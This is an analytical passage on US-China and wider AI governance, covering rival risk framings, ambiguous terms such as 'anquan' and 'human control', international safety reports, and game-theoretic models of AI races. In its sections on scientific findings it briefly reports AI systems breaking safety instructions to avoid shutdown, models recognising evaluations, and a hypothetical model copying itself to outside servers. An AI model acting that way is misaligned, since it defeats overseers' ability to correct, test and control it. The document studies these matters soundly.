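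China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American one. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* thought the timing was "no coincidence". Another contributor wrote that China treats AI as state-led infrastructure tied to Belt and Road diplomacy, while the United States treats it as central to economic growth and national security. This contrast is useful but somewhat oversimplified, because Chinese leaders also say AI will drive economic growth, and the United States also exports AI to win allies.

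At the same conference in Shanghai, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) listed Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members and gave the aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Asia Times (2026) described China's 28 partners as mainly from the Global South. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, called the agreement a treaty. It provides more than a declaration would, since the organisation has members and a seat, but its broad aim does not commit members to restricting any particular system.

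China appeals to these countries by arguing that unequal access to AI is itself a danger. At the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "bridging AI divides" and presented capacity building as the central task. Jia also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

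Spelled out, the argument is that countries without AI may fall behind those that have it, and will then depend on foreign suppliers who can raise prices or cut them off. They will also lack engineers who can examine the systems they import. This last point connects access with safety, as does the initiative's call for help with closing the gap in "AI and its governance capacity".

China stands to gain from this argument. The Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) noted that China promotes open-source AI by arguing that accessibility will spread the benefits. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported that a large Chinese delegation at a UN technology summit in July 2026 argued that free Chinese models were the future for most of the world. Trump administration officials were absent. China's self-interest does not make the argument wrong,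 and Kratsios had also described many countries' lack of AI in New Delhi, where he offered American products to fill the gap. The two governments agree on this need and are competing to meet it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European officials have had to answer criticism from Washington while regulating AI more than the United States or China. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" between the United States, Europe and China at the Paris summit.

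The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out AI's economic, environmental and social benefits before its risks. The Act grades uses of AI by risk, rather than tracing the risks to a foreign enemy or, for the most part, to criminals. Companies and governments may not use AI for social scoring. They may use it to choose job applicants or assess borrowers only if they and the developers meet duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbot providers must let users know that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems carry few or no new duties. Separate rules cover the most capable general models. The Act is meant to benefit people in the EU, by protecting their health, safety and fundamental rights, and companies that want one set of rules across the single market.

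In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The main group had been due to apply that August and will now apply from December 2027. Duties for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that technical standards were late and that companies needed relief. The Act's explanation of why hiring software is dangerous stayed the same, so comparing only descriptions of risk would miss a major change in European policy.

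Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would prioritise AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington.

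The new name makes malicious people sound like the main source of risk, but the institute's work remained broader. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and making them act as people intend.

### India, Brazil and African states

Many other governments see missing out on AI's benefits as a principal risk. India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, argued there that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, energy, talent and data are scarcest. India organised its own summit in 2026 around "People, Planet and Progress", with subjects that included access to AI resources and safe and trusted AI. India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint". The government also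 subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups.

Brazil called its 2024 national plan "AI for the Good of All" and set aside about 23 billion reais over several years, partly for a supercomputer and for language models trained in Portuguese. Its legislators have also addressed risks other than exclusion from AI's benefits. In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill that grades AI systems by risk, much as the EU does.

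The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy puts development first and calls for investment in data, computing and skills. It also warns that systems built elsewhere, on data that includes few Africans, would serve Africans badly. This risk combines exclusion with accident. For example, a diagnostic program trained on patients in Boston may fail at a clinic in Malawi.

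Governments of the Global South generally want AI to spread more widely, and may see a proposal to restrict powerful models as a proposal to exclude them. Görgen describes them as watching "from the sidelines" while Washington and American companies set the rules. A safety agreement between the United States and China could increase their resentment unless it also offered other countries benefits such as access to test results or help examining imported systems.

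### Whether "benefits and risks" states a judgment

When several governments sign a text about AI's benefits and risks, each may have considered the evidence and concluded that AI will do much good and could do grave harm. Or one may care about growth, another about access and a third about weapons, and all can sign because the text doesn't set priorities among them. Liu called the two governments' agreement on "stability" in May 2026 "a mutually useful ambiguity", and a phrase about AI could serve the same purpose.

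If a government believes what it says about AI's benefits and risks, we would expect it to describe roughly the same balance between them in its own documents as in joint ones, and to different audiences. We would also expect it to name particular dangers and commit resources to reducing them. If it uses this language only for convenience, the balance should appear mainly in joint texts, and drafters should tend to remove the named dangers from those texts.

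The American record suggests that the joint wording was chosen for convenience. In September 2026 the White House agreed to discuss "risks and benefits" with China, and two months later Trump called AI almost completely good. But American officials have been more specific about the dangers at home, where they test AI for cyber and weapons capabilities, than they have been with China. They appear to believe that some of the risks are real but to leave the details out of the joint wording.

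Chinese officials have consistently paired AI's benefits with its risks in their own texts since 2023, which is evidence that the pairing reflects their judgment rather than convenience. But Xi changed the emphasis with the audience. He called AI an engine of growth in his message to APEC in Shenzhen, as IANS reported. When Trump was present, he stressed safety and human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is only modest evidence of convenience, because a leader can sincerely hold both views and an economic forum is a natural place to talk about growth.

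Successive drafts of a joint text would show more than any speech about whether a government believes AI has both benefits and risks or only finds that wording convenient. If negotiators replaced "models that help design pathogens" with "risks", researchers could find out who objected and why. Budgets would also be useful evidence, as would any change in a government's own rules after a serious incident. The most direct test would be to offer both governments a sentence that names one danger and one duty. A government that believes in both the benefits and the risks has some reason to sign it, while one that only wanted convenient wording will probably ask to return to the vaguer version.

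### The descriptions compared

| Government and text | Order | Main risks | Blamed for them | Intended beneficiaries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, executive order, 2023 | Benefit, then risk; safety is the first principle | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, bias, lost jobs | Irresponsible use; some models' own behaviour | Americans, workers and consumers included | Reporting of safety tests |
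| US, Vance's speech and Action Plan, 2025 | Benefit | Overregulation; weapons, cyberattacks, theft of technology | Regulators, large companies, adversaries | American workers; allies | Fewer rules, model testing, export controls |
| US, statements of autumn 2026 | Benefit | "Bad elements"; global governance | International bodies | The US and its partners | Voluntary commitments; limited dialogue |
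| China, Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Benefit, then risk | Misuse, loss of human control, blocked access | Terrorists, criminals, technological monopolies | Humanity, especially developing countries | Graded testing, open source, a UN institution |
| China, UN statement and new organisation, 2026 | Benefit | Unequal access | Pressure to take sides | Developing countries | Capacity building; a body in Shanghai |
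| EU, AI Act, 2024 | Benefit, then risk | Harm to health, safety and rights | Particular uses of AI | People and companies in the EU | Duties graded by risk, some now postponed |
| UK, renamed institute, 2025 | Risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | Mainly malicious users | The British public | Testing and research |
| India, Paris speech and guidelines, 2025 | Benefit | Exclusion | Scarce computing power, data and talent | Indians and the Global South | Shared resources; light regulation |
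| Brazil, national plan and Senate bill, 2024 | Benefit in the plan | Dependence; harm to rights | Lack of national capacity; particular uses | Brazilians | Public investment; graded rules |
| African Union, Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Benefit | Exclusion; systems that fit Africans badly | Scarce infrastructure; unrepresentative data | Africans | Investment in data, computing and skills |

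## When a recognition of risk is shared

A joint sentence about AI's risks can rest on a good deal of agreement or on almost none, and the wording alone rarely settles which. It helps to distinguish four levels of recognition:

1. Both sides mention a risk separately. China's Global AI Governance Initiative and President Biden's executive order came out twelve days apart in October 2023, and both raised misuse and human control. Neither government needed the other's agreement, or even its attention, to write what it did.
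2. Both sign the same words. The United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in the *International AI Safety Report*, located "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI.
3. Both hold the same account of how the harm would come about and how likely it is. Washington and Beijing have published no such account for AI. An older example is the ozone layer. By 1986 an international scientific assessment had explained how chlorine from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroys ozone, and had estimated the losses at different rates of production. Diplomats could then argue about limits from the same figures.
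4. Both rank the risk high enough to give something up. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

Governments don't always go through these levels in order. At Montreal they accepted cuts while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. A shared account of a risk may also lead to little action. Most governments have accepted for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they still dispute who should cut emissions.

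In the strict sense, governments share a recognition of risk only if each accepts that the danger is real and knows that the others accept it. A signature is some evidence of this, but a government can sign a statement it doesn't believe.

### Common knowledge

Suppose engineers in the United States discover that a new model can copy itself to outside servers, and engineers in China discover the same about one of theirs. Both governments know of the danger, but neither knows that the other knows. Each might continue development because it assumes that its rival sees no danger.

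A private message is of limited help. If Washington tells Beijing what it has found, it can't be sure that the message reached the right people until Beijing confirms it, and Beijing then can't be sure that its confirmation arrived, and so on. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players communicate over a slightly unreliable line and each will take a risky step only if the other does. He proved that perfectly rational players never take the step, however many confirmations get through. Real officials don't need endless confirmation, but they do worry about whether a private assurance has the leader's backing.

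The players lack common knowledge, a concept that the philosopher David Lewis developed in 1969. A fact *p* is common knowledge between A and B if both know *p*, both know that both know *p*, and so on without end.

A public event can establish at once that both sides recognize the risk and that each knows the other does. When two presidents announce a joint statement on camera, each sees the other do it and sees that the other is watching, so neither has to send a confirmation. Their ministries, companies and allies see it too. An official in Beijing can afterwards raise the subject with an American counterpart without first finding out whether it is welcome.

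But the statement makes it common knowledge only that both presidents made it. It remains uncertain whether they believe it, because a government can sign a declaration without giving up much. A government that delays a profitable model or admits foreign inspectors gives its rival much better evidence of what it believes.

### Common and rival dangers

Two governments may both sincerely fear AI but fear different things. A common danger harms both countries, whoever causes it. For example, if a terrorist used a model to help make a contagious pathogen, the disease would spread in both countries no matter where the model was developed. A rival danger is an advantage the other side might gain, such as better autonomous drones or faster code-breaking.

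A simple way to test whether rival governments share a risk is to ask whether one would be glad if the other solved the problem. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers stopped their models from helping terrorists, but not if Chinese engineers made their military drones more reliable, though both projects might count as AI safety.

The phrase "AI security risk" can refer to a danger both countries face or to a danger one country sees in the other. An American official could use it to mean pathogens or Chinese espionage, and a Chinese official could use it to mean pathogens or an American embargo on chips. If they both sign a text about "AI security risks", they may have agreed about pathogens, or each may have recorded a complaint about the other.

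Cyber capabilities are hard to classify because the same software flaw, once found, can be repaired for everyone's benefit or kept secret for spying. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Chinese and American users of Firefox benefit equally from those repairs. However, developers gave only selected organisations access to their strongest models of this type, and a government without access could reasonably suspect that someone with access was keeping a few flaws for spying.

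In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) look for "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by working together. These areas include some risk thresholds, evaluations and verification methods. The paper compares them with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. The comparison is sound for a test that detects whether an AI model helps users make nerve agents. It is weaker for research that makes AI agents reliable, since the same paper describes unreliability as a leading obstacle to adoption. A government that shared such research would make its rival's agents safer but also help its rival's companies sell them.

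### Deliberate ambiguity

Diplomats sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way, which is often called constructive ambiguity. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of their communiqué stated that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". American officials insisted they had only taken note of the position. The two countries opened embassies anyway and still disagree about Taiwan.

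A precise text would probably have prevented that agreement, so the ambiguity was worth having. Ambiguity works best when neither side needs to act on the disputed word soon. In an AI incident, officials might have hours to decide whether an event is a "serious risk" that they must report, and a phrase they had left vague to get the agreement signed would not help them. Trump has not defined his "minimum guardrails", which postpones the same difficulty.

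Ambiguity also weakens common knowledge. If a phrase has two meanings, each government knows that the other has signed it but not which danger the other has recognized.

### *Anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so the ambiguity need not be deliberate. The word appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, network security, national security and the UN Security Council. Spanish *seguridad* and Russian *bezopasnost* have a similar range.

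Two accounts of the first UN Global Dialogue from the same Chinese news agency illustrate this. Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* ("The international community calls for an inclusive AI governance system that benefits all"), reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted any agreement to put *anquan* first, especially that of children. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) uses "safety" here, which is clearly right. But the Chinese article also cites Song Haitao, a Shanghai researcher on the UN's scientific panel, on developing countries that lack the capacity for *anquan* audits. Such an audit might check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, or whether an intruder could steal its data. Song's sentence could refer to either kind of audit, and the English article omits it.

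The Chinese word can also obscure a change of policy. Britain's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the AI Security Institute, can have the same name in Chinese, unless the translator uses a less common word for "security". Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, devoted a podcast to whether the Paris summit marked a formal pivot from AI safety to AI security, a question that is awkward to ask in Chinese.

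If the two governments promised to cooperate on AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", Chinese officials could cite their censorship of chatbots as evidence that they were keeping the promise, and American officials could cite their export controls. Both claims would have some justification, even though neither policy would make a model less likely to escape its operators. Negotiators can avoid much of this ambiguity by using longer terms that engineers already use, such as *gongneng anquan* (functional safety) and *xinxi anquan* (information security), or by describing the harm without using the word *anquan*.

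### "Human control"

The phrase "human control" is easy to translate but ambiguous. It could mean that a person approves each of an AI system's actions in advance, that a person watches the system and can intervene, or only that a person chose its goal and can switch it off.

Two companies might both use AI agents to pay their suppliers. At one, a clerk approves every payment, so people plainly control the agent. At the other, the agent makes ten thousand payments overnight and a manager reads a summary the next morning, when it is possible to stop the agent but perhaps too late to get the money back. Both companies could truthfully tell a regulator that their agents are under human control.

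A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists interruptibility (people can stop the agent), legibility (people can follow what it is doing) and human oversight as separate principles. An agent might satisfy one and fail the others. The UN's scientific panel found that nobody had yet turned human oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure, specifying when people must intervene and what they must be able to reverse. It added that putting a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the results. The panel would rather assign people to tasks with the most uncertainty or ethical judgment.

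The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. By that definition, a model that obeys a terrorist is still under human control. A promise to keep AI under human control would therefore not commit two governments to preventing misuse.

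### Building a common factual basis

Since 2023, scientists have tried to give governments an account of AI's risks that does not come from a rival. The largest effort is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs. For the second edition, published in February 2026, more than 30 writers reviewed research that had appeared before December 2025. Outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel commented on drafts. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. China was one of the 29. The advisers gave only technical feedback and the writers had the final say, so China's participation does not show that Beijing accepted the findings.

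The writers sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms that follow from widespread use, such as lost jobs). They found growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

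The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, has a wider membership. Its 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, all serving in a personal capacity, and Bengio chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members produced their preliminary report in three months and released it in July 2026. They affirmed broad agreement with the findings, but none had to endorse every point.

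The panel found that capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It saw no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and noted that systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may not have good evidence of a danger until it is too late to act. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot give a shared account of the dangers that rival armies pose to each other.

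*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) addresses a narrower question, what safety researchers should work on. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. Its drafters combined the first *International AI Safety Report* with research agendas from companies and institutes, then revised the result over several rounds of comments. They grouped the priorities under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added society's resilience to failures and misuse, because prevention had shown gaps. Researchers can agree on priorities like these more easily than on dangers, because someone who thinks an AI-assisted epidemic very unlikely may still want a good test for that risk.

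Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) choose whom they meet with and can be blunter. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The red lines from Beijing also cover systems that seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the participants called AI safety a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their proposal to require developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross such lines. Companies would bear the burden of proof, and neither China nor the United States would have to inspect the other's laboratories. The Shanghai meeting discussed misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people intend.

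Several of these efforts involve the same people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee and has taken part in the dialogues. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, like Bengio a Turing Award winner, advises the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the Singapore committee and has signed three of the dialogues' statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The documents also cite one another. It is significant that leading scientists from both countries can write a common text, but because of this overlap, four such texts don't amount to four separate confirmations.

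### Where the experts disagree

The scientists agree much more about how AI could cause harm than about how likely the worst harms are. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others think that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that people monitoring them would notice in time. A catastrophe would require systems to have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity, and the experts disagree about all three.

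Their report concluded that current systems did not yet have the abilities. That conclusion was based on 2025 models, and agents have since learned to complete much longer tasks without help. This weakens one reason for scepticism, though a sceptic may still doubt that capable systems would turn against their operators.

Two documents from July 2026 give different impressions of biological risk. The Singapore group warned that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". The UN panel agreed that AI was lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but said the extent of the risk was poorly understood. Both could be right, but a health ministry that read only the Singapore text would probably ask for more money than one that read only the UN's.

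Disagreement about priorities may matter more to diplomats. Two Chinese researchers and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They rank misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks. They think catastrophic risks could be far-reaching, but that the conditions that could trigger them need more study.

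One proposal is for governments to adopt a shared vocabulary of risk. This would help because China's national framework divides risks into endogenous, application and derivative ones, which do not match the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report*. But a shared vocabulary would not by itself make governments agree on priorities. America's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from the federal risk framework, so the American and Chinese governments would find it hard to agree on how high to rank false information, even if they used the same term for it.

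### Whether agreement among scientists moves governments

When the panel's report came out, Guterres said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand," according to a United Nations press release (2026). The hope behind such reports is that governments with the same facts will come to want similar things.

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known argument that shared expertise can lead governments to cooperate. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that leaders turn to such experts when they face a problem they do not understand, and that the experts then shape what the leaders think is at stake and may take posts in their ministries. He had earlier found that Mediterranean governments supported pollution control more strongly where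 marine scientists gained influence inside the administration. In the same 1992 collection, Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists had developed the idea of nuclear arms control and passed it to Soviet counterparts, partly through unofficial meetings, before the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

The AI dialogues resemble those meetings, and some participants have access to officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a member of the Singapore steering committee, also heads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

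Critics object that governments choose the science that suits them. In the ozone talks, the United States wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, as it had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories could easily meet. Both sides had the same science, and each proposed the remedy that required the least change from its own industry.

There is similar evidence about AI. The United States backed the first *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the second, although the evidence for several risks had grown in between. The blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* criticizes this decision. A change of government explains the refusal better than any change in the science. Washington may not have rejected the findings, since it later ordered classified tests for some of the same cyber capabilities.

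China has been selective in a different way. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) repeated the UN panel's warning that safeguards were falling behind. The agency's longer Chinese article gave more space to Song's remarks that developing countries lack capacity and that China is helping them through the UN. Many other governments share this emphasis. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups put safety first.

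The objection explains well which remedies governments prefer, but less well how they come to fear something. Diplomats would have had no reason to discuss spray cans without the chemists who studied CFCs in the 1970s, and officials now test AI models for dangers that researchers described first. Scientists therefore seem better able to get governments to consider a danger than to prioritize it, especially while scientists disagree about how likely it is.

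Findings that go against a government's own policy would be a harder test of Haas's argument. The UN panel, including its two Chinese members, concluded that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once they have published a model's weights, yet China promotes such releases. The panel also concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, yet the United States relies on voluntary commitments. If either government changed its policy because of these findings, that would be much better evidence for Haas's argument than its signing another document.

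## The argument from shared risk to cooperation

Even if scientists persuade officials in Washington and Beijing that AI could cause a catastrophe neither country would escape, the two governments may not cooperate to prevent it. Each government controls only its own policy, and a policy that makes the catastrophe more likely may still be the better choice for each.

### Five steps of cooperation

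Governments cooperate when they change what they do together, and not only what they think. Over a dangerous technology, cooperation can go as far as any of five steps. The United States and the Soviet Union took all of them over nuclear weapons:

1. A joint statement: in Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one.
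2. Regular talks: in 1972 the two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met to deal with disputes about their arms treaties.
3. Exchange of information: in 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.
4. Reciprocal limits: in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors.
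5. Verified limits: the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

Later steps usually require more of a government, though the dates show that it need not take them in order. Governments that intend to keep racing can still issue a statement or hold a meeting. Only limits require them to give up something they could otherwise do, so the claim that shared risk leads to cooperation needs the most evidence there.

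### The premises

To get from a shared danger to limits on AI, one needs at least these premises:

1. Both governments think the danger is large.
2. Neither can remove it alone.
3. Joint restraint is worth more to each than a lead.
4. Each can see whether the other complies.
5. Each can bind its own companies.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a short version of the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could replace people at most intellectual work. They conclude that if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race, cooperation is "far from unrealistic". In their final ranking, a government prefers joint restraint, followed by racing alone, both sides racing, and restraining itself alone. The argument depends mostly on that ranking, which a government could reject while agreeing that AI is dangerous.

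### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Two simple games show why the ranking matters. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both betray.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter has reason to leave only if he fears that someone else will. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a hunter who voices this suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

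To get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats have to change what the players stand to gain or lose, for instance by adding a penalty. In a stag hunt, each player already wants to cooperate, so diplomats have to assure each one that the other will too.

### An illustration

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two governments each decide whether to race or to restrain AI development. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both restrain themselves, each gets 0. The chance of catastrophe is *q* if one races and *p* if both do. On average, a government that races alone gets 10 − 100*q* and the other gets −10 − 100*q*. If both race, each gets −100*p* on average.

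| Chance of catastrophe | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 5%, *p* = 10% | 0 | +5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *q* = 15%, *p* = 20% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| *q* = 5%, *p* = 20% | 0 | +5 | −15 | −20 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 5 instead of 0 if the rival restrains itself, and −10 instead of −15 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe, although both know the danger and would have preferred joint restraint. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only when *q* exceeds 10 per cent, which is the gain from a lead (10) divided by the loss from a catastrophe (100).

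In the stag hunt, each government does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 0 and racing −5; if the rival races, restraint is worth −25 and racing −20. Let *r* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth −25(1 − *r*) on average, and racing is worth −5*r* − 20(1 − *r*). The two are equal when *r* is one half, so each government restrains itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

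Suppose now that Washington believes the chances are 5 and 10 per cent, while Beijing believes they are 15 and 20 per cent (or the other way round). Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing knows this and races too, because −20 is better than −25. If Beijing's figures are right, both countries now run a 20 per cent risk, even though Beijing understood it from the start. Recognition by one side is therefore not enough for cooperation. Even if both sides privately believe the higher figures, that is not enough unless it is common knowledge between them.

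Greater danger does not always make rivals cooperate. In the game of Chicken, each side does best by racing alone, but a race between both is the worst outcome for each because the second racer adds so much risk. Jervis notes that this game can arise when a breakdown in cooperation would be very harmful. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will race regardless, because a rival that believes this has to give way. A bolder government may therefore exploit one that openly fears a catastrophe.

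### How large the danger must look

Officials may sincerely think AI is dangerous and still think being first is worth the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this tradeoff in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either hurried. If only one country hurries, the cautious one has a probability *x*, less than 0.5, of being first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, meaning that the expected gain from hurrying exceeds the shared loss. When the gain is smaller than the loss, they are in a game like the stag hunt.

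The RAND researchers assume that both countries see the risks and rewards identically, and they list this among the model's limitations. This is a large limitation because countries can judge the same threat differently. Jervis recalls that Britain and France faced the same Germany after the First World War, yet France felt more threatened and kept the larger army.

One reply is that the danger need not look likely. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar model. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to produce a stag hunt, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. This seems right, but it shifts the dispute from how likely the catastrophe is to how bad it would be compared with how good winning would be, and governments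 have no agreed way to measure that.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. It cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the new safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain in 2023 and 2024. By the paper's publication in May 2026, Trump had revoked the order and both countries had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so the trend is less clear than the paper suggests. The polls also don't measure opinion in Beijing.

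### Whether one country could remove the danger alone

An American official might accept that racing is dangerous and conclude that the United States should get further ahead. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) partly supports this conclusion. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus that team's safety level. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

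When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes more precautions as its lead grows, from hardly any when it is only just ahead to all of them when it is far enough ahead. By this reasoning, export controls that slow China down would make the world safer without China's agreement.

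But the model stops when somebody builds the first AI. Roussel and colleagues' model stops there too, and they admit that a loser might later build its own system. The winner's caution would not protect anyone if the loser were careless. A careful leader also could not prevent a terrorist from misusing a model that a company in the other country had published. Roussel and colleagues also find a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A lead may therefore allow time for safety work, but the leader can't count on keeping it during that work.

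### Joint restraint against a lead

Governments find it hardest to accept the premise that joint restraint is worth more than a lead, partly because a lead also protects them from a rival's lead. Jervis calls this kind of problem the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He thinks fear of exploitation drives it most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a distant disturbance became a threat because it was an island, but Austria had strong neighbours on its borders and couldn't wait.

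In the illustration, if the chances stay at 15 and 20 per cent but a lone restrainer loses 30 to the racer instead of 10, the game is still a stag hunt, since racing against a restrained rival is no more attractive than before. But each government now needs to be about 83 per cent confident that the other will restrain itself, up from 50 per cent.

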